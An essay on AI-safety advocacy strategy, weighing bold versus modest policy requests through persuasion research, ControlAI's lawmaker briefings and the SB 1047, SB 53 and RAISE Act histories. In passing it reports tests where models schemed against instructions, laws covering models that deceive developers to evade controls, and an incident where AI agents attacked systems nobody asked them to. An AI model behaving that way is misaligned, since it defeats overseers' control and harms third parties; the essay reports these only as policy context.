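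*The remarkable robustness of the first-offer effect* reports that low-power negotiators did better when they made the first offer, whether the talks covered one issue or several. This would give a small advocacy group a reason to show a legislator draft language before the industry does. However, three of Petrowsky and colleagues' four corrected estimates of the first-offer advantage are indistinguishable from zero.

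Most of the experiments don't measure effects on a negotiator's reputation. In Petrowsky and colleagues' analysis, 357 of the 374 effects came from people who dealt with each other only once. *Winning a battle but losing the war*, a paper on the drawbacks of anchoring, cites evidence that experienced negotiators earned more than others, but not when they had a reputation for grabbing the largest share. It concludes that anchoring can bring short-term gains and long-term losses. A lobbyist meets the same committee staff for years, and once they learn that she settles for half of what she asks, they will discount her next request. This should mainly hurt advocates who inflate their opening requests. An advocate who asks for a ban because she wants one isn't haggling, but she may have to explain that to an official who assumes everyone haggles.

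### How far a warning can go

A warning can also be far from what the listener believes. In 1966, Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko had students read an essay arguing that people need less sleep than they think. The recommended amount varied from eight hours a night, roughly what most students already believed, down to none. Some students read that the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others that he was a YMCA director. With both authors, students' opinions changed more as the recommended amount fell, until it reached three hours for the YMCA director and one hour for the physiologist. Recommendations below those amounts changed opinions less.

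A simple formula produces this pattern. Suppose a claim is d hours from the listener's own view, and his trust in the source falls steadily with distance until it reaches zero at a distance D. His opinion then moves by

d × (1 − d/D)

When d is small, the listener has little room to move, and when it is large, he trusts the source less, so he moves most when d is half of D. Setting D at 10 for the YMCA director and 14 for the physiologist puts the peaks where Bochner and Insko found them, at distances of five and seven hours. The director then shifts the listener by 2.5 hours when he recommends three hours of sleep, but by only 2.1 hours when he recommends one. The physiologist shifts him by 3.5 hours when he recommends one. In this formula, an overstated claim moves the listener less than a claim at the peak would, but it still moves him toward the source's view unless it is so extreme that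 he no longer trusts the source at all.

When Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, tells an official that AI might kill everyone, he is probably more persuasive than he would be with a milder warning. An unknown campaigner who says the same may be less persuasive than if she had claimed less. Rather than hedge, she could begin with what Hinton and the heads of the AI companies have said, much as Soares recommends, and give her own estimate once the official knows that she isn't alone.

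Hinton's standing gives more weight to a warning about AI's dangers than to a proposed remedy. Bochner and Insko's physiologist was writing about the human body, his own subject. Someone who understands how neural networks learn doesn't necessarily know whether China would keep to a treaty, and an official might reasonably trust an arms control negotiator more about that. A campaign for a ban may therefore need different people to give the warning and to ask for the ban.

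At least one experiment on distance found no peak. Its readers moved a constant fraction of the way towards the message's position, regardless of what they thought of its source. Also, few students had taken a public stand on sleep, and social judgment theory predicts that people who are heavily involved in an issue will reject positions that others would consider. A senator who has campaigned against AI regulation might reject positions much closer to their own than the students did, while one who has never thought about superintelligence might be easier to persuade than the students were.

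### When the remedy casts doubt on the danger

The best experimental evidence against large requests concerns solution aversion. Troy Campbell explains the reaction in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014): "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies, three of them on environmental problems such as climate change. In one experiment, participants learned about climate science along with a proposed policy response, which was either market-friendly or a form of government regulation. Among Republicans, 55% agreed with the science when the policy was market-friendly, but only 22% did when it was regulation. The fourth study, on crime, found similar scepticism among supporters of gun control, so the reaction is not confined to conservatives.

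A difference of 33 percentage points is as large as the one in Cialdini's first experiment and more than twice the average effect later researchers found for door-in-the-face requests. In the pivotal legislator model, even a modest loss of belief would lead the legislator to reject some laws he would otherwise accept. If an unwelcome request lowers his ideal strictness from 3 to 2.5 while the present law stays at 1, the strictest law he will accept falls from 5 to 4.

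But the climate experiment varied the kind of remedy rather than its size. A rule requiring AI companies to report their safety tests is government regulation, as is a ban, so hearing about either might make a Republican who dislikes regulation doubt the danger. An advocate worried about solution aversion might do better to change the type of remedy than to shrink it. For example, she could propose that AI companies carry insurance against catastrophic accidents, which would let the market price the risk. A ban might even offend some conservatives less than a licensing agency would, since many who distrust regulators have supported a ban on human cloning.

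Solution aversion and Soares's argument about small requests could both be true of different people, though they seem to predict opposite things. An official who would hate a ban has a motive to believe that nobody needs one. An official with no strong feelings about regulation may instead treat the size of the request as a clue to whether the advocate means what she says. So a large request seems most promising with legislators who have not yet taken a side, and riskiest with those whose principles or donors it threatens.

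Presenting the remedy last might also help. Participants in the climate experiment knew the proposed policy when they judged the science. An advocate could explain the danger and ask the official what he thinks of it before describing the remedy. He would then have committed to a view before he had a reason to resist it. This may not work for long, because after a few years of public campaigning for a ban, the official will have guessed the remedy before the meeting starts.

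### Numbers, ranges and vague words

Many advocates soften their warnings because they think listeners will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this belief in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments, one of them run on the BBC News website, 5,780 participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that the true number might be higher or lower.

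Readers noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or in words, but they lost only a little trust in the figure and its source. Most of that loss came from the verbal version. A range shows how wrong the figure could be, but a reader told only that "there is some uncertainty" has to guess, and may guess that the error is large.

An advocate who says "I'd put it between 10% and 30%" is therefore unlikely to lose much credibility by giving the range, and will probably do better than one who calls the risk uncertain but potentially serious. The official also can't tell whether the second advocate means one in five or one in a million, which is Soares's complaint about vague phrases.

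The results should be applied to AI risk with care, because van der Bles and colleagues used measured figures. A statistical office can explain how it arrived at a range for immigration. There is no data on how often superintelligence causes extinction, so a range for extinction expresses a judgement, and a sceptical official may ask where it came from. The ranges in AI are also much wider. An official could take a range like the 25% to 90% that Soares mentioned as a sign that the advocate has no idea, unless she explains why his decision should be the same at either end.

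These experiments also did not test hedging, because participants could not tell what the source privately thought or learn later that it had played down a danger.

### Warnings about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination and disinformation, as critics of the warnings often say. In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. Those who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe and stayed just as concerned about present harms.

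This gives advocates one less reason to keep quiet about extinction. If a legislator who cares about deepfakes reacts as the participants did, an advocate can raise extinction with him without making him care less about deepfakes. But legislators can worry about more issues than they have time to address. A committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence in March may have no room for one on deepfakes until June.

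Hoes and Gilardi also found that people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This gives some support to advocates who prefer to open with hacking or chatbots that befriend children. But headlines take a few seconds to read, while Soares was describing long conversations and a whole book, which could change someone's priorities in a way that a headline cannot.

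The headlines contained no request, so these experiments can't show whether asking for a ban makes an extinction warning more or less believable. No published experiment seems to have varied the size of an AI policy request while keeping the warning the same. It would not be hard to design one. Every participant would hear from the same advocate, who would describe the danger either bluntly or in hedged terms and ask for either a reporting law or a ban. The researchers would then measure how likely participants thought the danger was, whether they believed the advocate was sincere, and which laws they would support. A few weeks later, the researchers would make a second request to see whether the first had made participants more or less willing to grant it.

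Finding enough lawmakers would be harder. An experiment needs about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a typical size for the more modest effects of persuasion. Congress has only 535 members, and few of them fill in questionnaires. American states have about 7,400 legislators, so a survey that one in ten answered would yield about 740 responses, or 370 each for the large and small requests. That would nearly be enough to measure the average effect of the request, but not to tell whether it differs between Republicans and Democrats. Legislators also risk nothing by supporting a ban in a confidential survey, but if they vote for one, they have to face donors, party leaders and their next opponent.

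## Whether advocates misjudge what lawmakers will accept

Scaling back a request helps only if the advocate knows roughly what the official would accept. She finds out at once if she guesses too high, because he refuses. If she guesses too low, he agrees, and she never learns that he would have agreed to more.

Suppose in the pivotal legislator model the present law is at 1 and the lawmaker would accept anything up to 5. An advocate who proposes 3 gains 2 points when she could have gained 4, and one who proposes 7 gains nothing. Overestimating the lawmaker's limit loses more than underestimating it, which is a good reason for some caution. But a movement can keep underestimating the limit for years, because every small success seems to confirm its judgement.

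Many advocates never test what lawmakers will accept. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes a joint submission by about ten civil society organisations. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on AI, but their submission named no specific risk, not even hacking, for fear that an official who disagreed would throw the whole letter away. CeSIA declined to sign the submission, though it had removed the page about risks from its own website for similar reasons. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence.

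### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI did test how bluntly an advocate can describe the danger to lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recounts meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group had no contacts in Parliament, so it wrote to strangers and kept writing until they answered. Most of the people it met knew AI only from occasional use of a chatbot, and one staffer thought ChatGPT was good for nothing but chicken recipes.

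García Martínez did not open with a bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because a campaign group's adviser lacks the standing to make it. Instead, the lawmaker read the one-sentence warning of 2023 and its list of signatories. García Martínez then explained how developers make AI and described tests in which models had schemed against their instructions. Engineers have to show that a bridge or a medicine is safe before the public uses it, and García Martínez asked why AI should be different. Bochner and Insko's sleep experiment suggests roughly this approach for an unknown speaker.

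ControlAI then asked the lawmaker to support a public statement of three short paragraphs. The first repeats that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The second praises specialised AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

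When the group first showed this text to some staffers and MPs, all of them predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez almost believed them, but one in three of the lawmakers who attended the early briefings signed.

The number of signatories passed 100 around December 2025. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, it was 125 by 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster. By then, nearly half of the lawmakers who came to a meeting uncommitted went on to sign. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the total at "more than 125" at the end of July.

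The forecast was badly wrong, even though it came from people who worked in Parliament and knew their colleagues. The guests at Soares's dinner had misjudged an official in the same direction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recommends that advocates ask how many people a piece of discouraging advice comes from, and hear it from far more than a handful before diluting their central message.

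García Martínez also reports that support began to spread by itself after 40 or 50 names, as signers introduced their colleagues. The totals fit this account at first. The campaign grew from about 24 supporters (a third of 70) in mid-May 2025 to 100 by December, or about 11 a month. Over the next five months, it added about 5 a month. It had begun to press for a prohibition by then, which may have left less time for collecting signatures.

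### What a signature is worth

The statement described the danger bluntly but asked for little. ControlAI wanted much more. García Martínez, replying to readers as leticiagarcia (2025), listed an independent regulator, licences for training large models, and legal power to prohibit superintelligence. None of that was in the text the lawmakers signed. Their signatures are therefore good evidence against hedging, but little evidence of how lawmakers would respond to a request for a ban. Someone who favours modest requests could cite the same campaign in support.

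The request was also easy to grant. Labour had promised binding regulation before it won the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign without breaking with the party, and a Conservative could sign to embarrass the government for its delay. The sentence about extinction repeats what other people have said, so only the sentence about national security commits the signer to a strong claim of their own. In addition, 35% of the first 140 briefings were with peers, who never face an election.

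Signers may also want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who has led the campaign, told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". That is compatible with wanting to stop superintelligence, but it may not be what ControlAI hoped to hear, and it resembles Samin's old worry that a government warned about powerful AI will want its own.

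ControlAI invited lawmakers widely, but those who agreed to spend 45 minutes discussing AI with a stranger were probably more open to the subject than those who didn't reply. By lgonza's count, about 9% of all British parliamentarians had signed by May. That is enough to refute a prediction that none would sign, but it doesn't show how the other 91% would have reacted to a briefing.

The campaign also had no comparison group. If ControlAI had shown half of the lawmakers it approached a statement about "emerging risks", perhaps two-thirds of them would have signed, which would suggest that the word "extinction" put many off. Or perhaps fewer would have signed, because the milder text gave them no reason to bother. lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain, and it does well, gaining about 94 supporters a year against 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature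 law. But it might have gained them even faster with gentler wording. lgonza and a co-author also belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft.

The high rate of signing may reflect what lawmakers already thought more than the effect of the briefings. The head of CeSIA cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. ControlAI's meetings were longer and their subject was newer to the listener, so they may have done better, but a single meeting is unlikely to have persuaded half of a sceptical audience. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings produced a new supporter, that accounts for 78 of the 125 names. The other 47 or so must have signed by email, on a colleague's word or before the meeting began. This fits the view that many lawmakers were willing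 to sign but nobody had asked them.

Signatures did lead to some action. Supporters raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 other MPs co-sponsored it. About 46 of the statement's signers were MPs, so at most about a quarter of them put their names to the amendment.

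The best evidence about a larger request came that September. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and to seek an international agreement. If all of them had signed the earlier statement, they would be about three-quarters of its Westminster supporters, and the share is lower if some had not. Either way, many British lawmakers will support a ban in public.

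It is harder to say how these lawmakers came to their position. Most of them may have signed the small statement first, as the foot-in-the-door experiments would suggest, and AI had also become more alarming in the meantime. The measure they supported was also unlikely to take effect soon. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from backbenchers very rarely become law, and the government said it did not support this one.

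That refusal matters more than the number of names, because a British government with a majority decides which bills get parliamentary time. Ministers are therefore the key people to persuade, but ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers and peers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

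### Canada and the United States

ControlAI asked for more in Canada, where its *Campaign Statement* calls on the country to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, and 33 politicians have backed the statement.

| Where and when | What ControlAI requested | Lawmakers briefed | Supporters |
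|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, May 2025 | Binding regulation | 70+ | About one in three |
| Britain, May 2026 | Binding regulation | 160+ meetings | 125 |
| Canada, 2026 | An international ban | 120+ | 33 |
| United States, spring 2026 | A global ban | 18 members of Congress, plus staff at 90+ offices | No published count |

Thirty-three out of 120 is about 28%, not far below the one in three who signed the smaller request at a similar stage in Britain. This is weak evidence that asking for a ban lost ControlAI few supporters, because the Canadians could see that a hundred British colleagues had signed first, and a year of AI news separated the two campaigns. Martin Champoux also signed on behalf of the MPs of his party, the Bloc Québécois, so the 33 may include people who never attended a briefing.

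ControlAI's results in the United States are hard to judge without a count of its American supporters. Its staff say that new employees can get meetings without political connections, that support in one country makes lawmakers in the next take the subject more seriously, and that each round of meetings improves the briefing. These lessons are mainly about access to lawmakers. Other advocates in Washington have raised a ban or a pause with congressional staffers and got blank stares and a quick goodbye. Soares would want to know how confidently those advocates spoke.

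Some members of Congress talk about the danger. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Representative Dave Min. The head of CeSIA counts 40 current members who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as a human, a number that has doubled about every five and a half months. If that continued, more than half of Congress would have done so within about 15 months. But the head of CeSIA counts only about three members who push for safety even when it hurts them.

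*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used the AI model Claude to collect what lawmakers had said about AI, and found no substantial quotations from 151 of them. Among the rest, awareness of human-level AI was not widespread and did not follow party lines. Advocates have no evidence that the 151 are hostile, or that they would welcome a bolder request.

Advocates often can't tell from a meeting what a lawmaker will accept. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an account of meetings in 2023, described the Overton window as "extremely wide" because Congress had no settled opinions on AI yet. A reader replied that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. García Martínez found British parliamentarians just as polite, and learned to judge a meeting by whether the lawmaker signed, made an introduction or offered to host an event.

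Ambitious advocates can also misjudge what lawmakers will accept. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI a concrete chance of achieving an international prohibition within a few years. The group has an impressive record of collecting signatures, but no government has yet agreed to the ban, so there is much less evidence for this forecast than for one about how many more backbenchers will sign.

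### How politicians misread the public

Lawmakers also have to guess what their voters will accept, and they are often wrong. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American state politicians about their constituents' views on nine issues, such as gun control and abortion, and compared the answers with what constituents thought. Politicians in both parties believed their constituents were much more conservative than they actually were, and Republicans made the largest errors. One likely cause is that politicians judge opinion by the people who contact them, and Republican voters had been contacting them more.

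Politicians also tend to assume that voters agree with them. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found this among senior staffers in Congress, who misjudged their constituents' views on issues including background checks for gun buyers. The staffers who relied most on business and conservative groups for information made the largest errors. Later surveys found that politicians in several other countries also tend to project their own views onto the public.

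This research doesn't show in which direction politicians misjudge public opinion on AI, since a ban on superintelligence isn't clearly a left-wing or right-wing policy. If legislators assume voters share their views, one who dislikes a ban will think voters dislike it too, and one who has been persuaded will overestimate how many others have been. A legislator who hears from AI companies every week and from worried constituents twice a year will probably underestimate how worried voters are.

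ControlAI brings polls to its meetings, but polls may not correct lawmakers who misjudge their constituents' views. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 American legislators a free online display of opinion in their own districts. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging their constituents' views afterwards. Messages from voters may work better, though lgonza credits more than 10,000 emails from British constituents with only 5 to 10 of ControlAI's signatures.

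Citizens also misjudge one another's views. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans what share of the country supported climate policies such as a carbon tax and a requirement for renewable electricity. The average guess was between 37% and 43%, depending on the policy, while actual support was between 66% and 80%.

The MPs who told ControlAI that their colleagues would never sign also underestimated their colleagues' support. The finding by Sparkman and colleagues lends some support to Leahy and Alfour, who think that many people in AI safety want a halt and wrongly believe they are almost alone. But while Sparkman and colleagues could measure actual support for climate policy, nobody has a comparable figure for what AI researchers or members of Congress privately think of a ban.

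### What the public says about a pause or a ban

Polls have found majorities for both a pause and a ban, but their size depends on the wording. In April 2023, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Of those polled, 69% said yes and 13% said no. That same month, the research group Rethink Priorities worded the question itself and allowed a neutral answer, and found 51% in support and 25% opposed.

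In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60% of British adults favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proved safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation.

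The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want a conditional one, so advocates would be wrong to quote it as support for either alone. Few of these people had thought much about superintelligence before they were polled. The pollsters also didn't mention what a ban might cost or what China might do, which opponents would raise constantly in a real campaign. The polls are more than a year old, and much has happened in AI since. Still, the polls make it hard to argue that the public would find a ban outlandish.

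A legislator can know all this and still do nothing, because people who tell a pollster they favour a ban may not vote on the issue. Suppose 64% of his voters favour a ban, but only one in 50 of them, or 1.3% of the electorate, would change their vote over it. Suppose only 15% oppose it, but they include people who work for AI companies or own shares in them, and one in eight, or 1.9% of the electorate, would change their vote. He would then lose more votes than he gained by supporting the ban, even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than four to one.

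Leicht's complaint that AI is a low priority for voters is still partly right. The head of CeSIA notes that few people name AI as a worry unless the pollster brings it up, as the 2026 midterm poll on AI and data centres did. But AI is becoming a higher priority, and a small further rise would reverse the result in the example. If one in 25 supporters would change their vote instead of one in 50, the legislator would gain 2.6% and lose 1.9%.

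### A trial with real lawmakers

A randomized trial in real briefings could settle much of this, and lawmakers would have more at stake than in a confidential survey. An advocacy group would send every lawmaker the same invitation, because a bold invitation might attract different people from a mild one. Only after each lawmaker accepted would the group randomly choose which request to make. It would give everyone the same blunt account of the danger, then use the last five minutes to ask half of them to support a ban and the other half to support a reporting law.

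Besides counting signatures at the end, the researchers need a later test that is the same for every lawmaker, since an easier request should win more signatures. Six months later, the group could email all the lawmakers asking them to co-sponsor the same licensing bill, and record who agreed, who took another meeting and who had spoken about extinction in public. The lawmakers who heard the larger request should take the danger more seriously by then if Soares is right, whereas fewer of them should answer the email if Leicht is right.

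A trial could include enough lawmakers to detect a large difference. It would need about 133 in each group, or 266 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one in two lawmakers agreeing and one in three. ControlAI (2026) had briefed 279 by March. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% would take nearly 390 in each group, which probably means using American state legislatures. Trials with politicians are also practical. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a campaign group that sought meetings with 191 congressional offices, and randomly varied whether each office was told that the people attending were donors. When offices were told, the attendees met much more senior people.

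Lawmakers talk to each other, so one who is asked for a reporting law may hear about the ban from a colleague. The researchers could limit this problem by assigning whole state legislatures to one request or the other, but they would then need many more lawmakers, because members of the same legislature tend to react alike.

The advocates would also have to want both of the things they request. ControlAI refuses to support measures that do nothing about extinction, so it could not honestly lobby for every reporting law. But it has already made two requests it believes in, binding regulation in Britain and a prohibition in Canada. It plans to start work in the remaining G7 countries, and in France, Italy or Japan it could assign these two requests at random.

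The staffers and MPs who predicted that nobody would sign ControlAI's statement were wrong, but that was one statement in one country. Before the first meeting, the researchers should ask lobbyists, campaigners and legislative staff to write down what share of lawmakers they expect to agree to each request. A few hundred of these forecasts would show whether people in politics usually guess too low, and whether the advocates who ask for bans guess more accurately.

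## What AI bills and agreements asked for and what they obtained

Nobody has run such a trial, so the closest substitute is the record of bills and agreements that advocates have proposed. The officials who decided on them had something to lose, unlike the participants in an experiment. But nobody assigned the requests at random, and advocates made them at different times in a fast-changing field.

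### SB 1047 before and after the cuts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in early 2024. Its co-sponsors were three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice (now called Encode). *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft, describes a fairly demanding bill. It covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and others that performed about as well. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or to commit crimes on its own that did $500 million of damage. The developer had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury.

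A developer that couldn't rule out these capabilities would have to take precautions, including a way to shut the model down, and could not start training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates and issue safety standards.

Technology trade associations opposed the bill from the start. In July, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove or change what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought such provisions could be burdensome and antagonise people whose support the bill needed. CoinGeek reported that Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, warned Wiener in August that companies might leave California or stop releasing models there.

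Wiener accepted large cuts that month. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the removal of the Frontier Model Division and of criminal penalties for lying to the state. Anthropic then cautiously supported the bill, but still worried that another state agency could set binding rules for auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

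Soares describes the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as a bill for annual safety reports, and much of its final text fits that description. The bill required developers to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance. But before training a model, developers also had to have a way to shut it down, and they could not release it while there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing.

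So SB 1047 was more than a reporting bill, but Soares's description is fairer for the danger he cares about most. The bill had dropped the March draft's ban on starting to train a dangerous model. The remaining ban covered release and commercial use but exempted training and testing, and a superintelligence might escape during either. Developers still had to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks, but they would judge for themselves what that required, and the state could usually challenge their judgement only afterwards.

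### Two explanations for one veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model for anything risky, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He still wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

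Newsom's later conduct gives some support to the view of Soares's friend that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. A main reason he gave for rejecting SB 1047 was its focus on large models, yet he accepted the same focus once the duties were lighter. The weight of the duties therefore seems to have mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

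But weakening the bill had not made it more popular. An earlier version passed the state Senate 32 to 1, according to Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*. After the cuts, the final version passed 29 to 9. The obvious explanation is industry lobbying between the two votes, and opposition might have grown more if Wiener had refused to compromise. Still, the concessions didn't win over the opponents, as critics of the modest approach would expect.

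In Soares's view, the bill was so mild that politicians missed its purpose. Wiener did present it mildly, calling it "a light touch, commonsense measure" in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. He also said its purpose was to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised to do, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*. In the findings at the start of the bill, the legislature warned of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but did not mention extinction. Newsom did not mention it in his veto message either.

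The bill's purpose wasn't entirely hidden, though. Pluribus News put "doomsday" in its headline, and Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, well known for warning about AI, supported the bill. Its definition of critical harm included mass casualties caused by an AI acting with little human oversight. A governor who followed the debate would have known that some supporters feared more than cyberattacks, even if nobody had presented it to him as a bill about human extinction.

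Both explanations predict the veto, so the veto alone can't show which is right. In the pivotal legislator model, a veto shows only that the bill was stricter than the governor would accept. Either a weaker bill or a more worried governor could have prevented it. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing what Newsom would have done in 2024 with a milder bill, and with a bolder one that named extinction as its reason.

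Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the companies and investors lobbying against it certainly wouldn't have. Soares replied that because the real bill had failed, a different one might now seem to have had a better chance. This argument works only in hindsight. Suppose that in early 2024 the mild bill that was actually proposed had a 50% chance of becoming law, and a blunt one would have had a 20% chance. After the veto, the mild bill's chance is zero, while the blunt one would still have had some chance. But an advocate choosing between them in early 2024, who cared only about getting a law passed, should have chosen the mild one.

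### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on new rules. The group recommended disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections, and Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 around its advice. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, lists the main requirements: the largest companies must publish their safety plans, report the most serious incidents, and not punish employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect the following January.

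| | SB 1047, March 2024 draft | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Certify that the model won't be hazardous or add safeguards; no training at unreasonable risk | Have a safety plan, security and a means of shutdown | Large companies publish a safety plan |
| Before release | No release at unreasonable risk | No release at unreasonable risk | Publish a report on the model |
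| Outside audits | Only where appropriate | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of computing | $1 million |

SB 53 dropped most of the provisions that would have constrained companies directly under SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine fell from $100 million to $1 million. Yet SB 53 in one way describes the danger more bluntly. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists an AI model evading its developer's control, whereas SB 1047 approached the same idea through crimes committed without much human oversight. A bill can therefore ask for less without being less clear about the danger.

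Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode and helped sponsor both bills, thinks SB 1047 had to fail for SB 53 to succeed. The fight over the first bill introduced legislators to the subject, built a coalition and gave Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office. It also led Newsom, who said the bill had "created its own weather system", to convene the experts. In the SB 53 negotiations, Encode got the law to cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters more now that the leading companies hold back their strongest models.

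The expert group is good evidence for part of this account, because Newsom set it up in response to SB 1047. The door-in-the-face effect is a less likely explanation, since it fades when time passes between the two requests. But Revanur has reason to favor an account in which her group's defeat was useful. If Newsom would have signed something like SB 53 in 2024, the ambitious attempt delayed such a law by a year. And if Wiener had asked for even more in 2024, Newsom might have appointed the same experts.

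In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

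Two Democratic governors turned down a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and each then accepted a disclosure law. Together, their decisions are stronger evidence that SB 1047 asked for too much than the veto alone. They don't refute Soares, because neither governor received a bill whose sponsors said plainly that it was meant to prevent human extinction.

### How the laws are working

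SB 53 has led companies to make written promises that outsiders can check. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own published framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this and read the framework differently. Without the law, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise. But whether OpenAI broke the law depends largely on the wording of the framework, which the company writes and can change.

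SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report within 72 hours if a model did something no user had requested and thereby increased the risk of critical harm. This is close to what happened in the July attack on Hugging Face, when the agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. SB 53 mostly requires a report when someone has died or been injured, and nobody had. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is open to dispute. A broad duty to report incidents was one of the provisions that advocates gave up, and within a year they would have wanted it.

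Even SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, because a test set it off and the bill's ban on dangerous use exempted reasonable testing.

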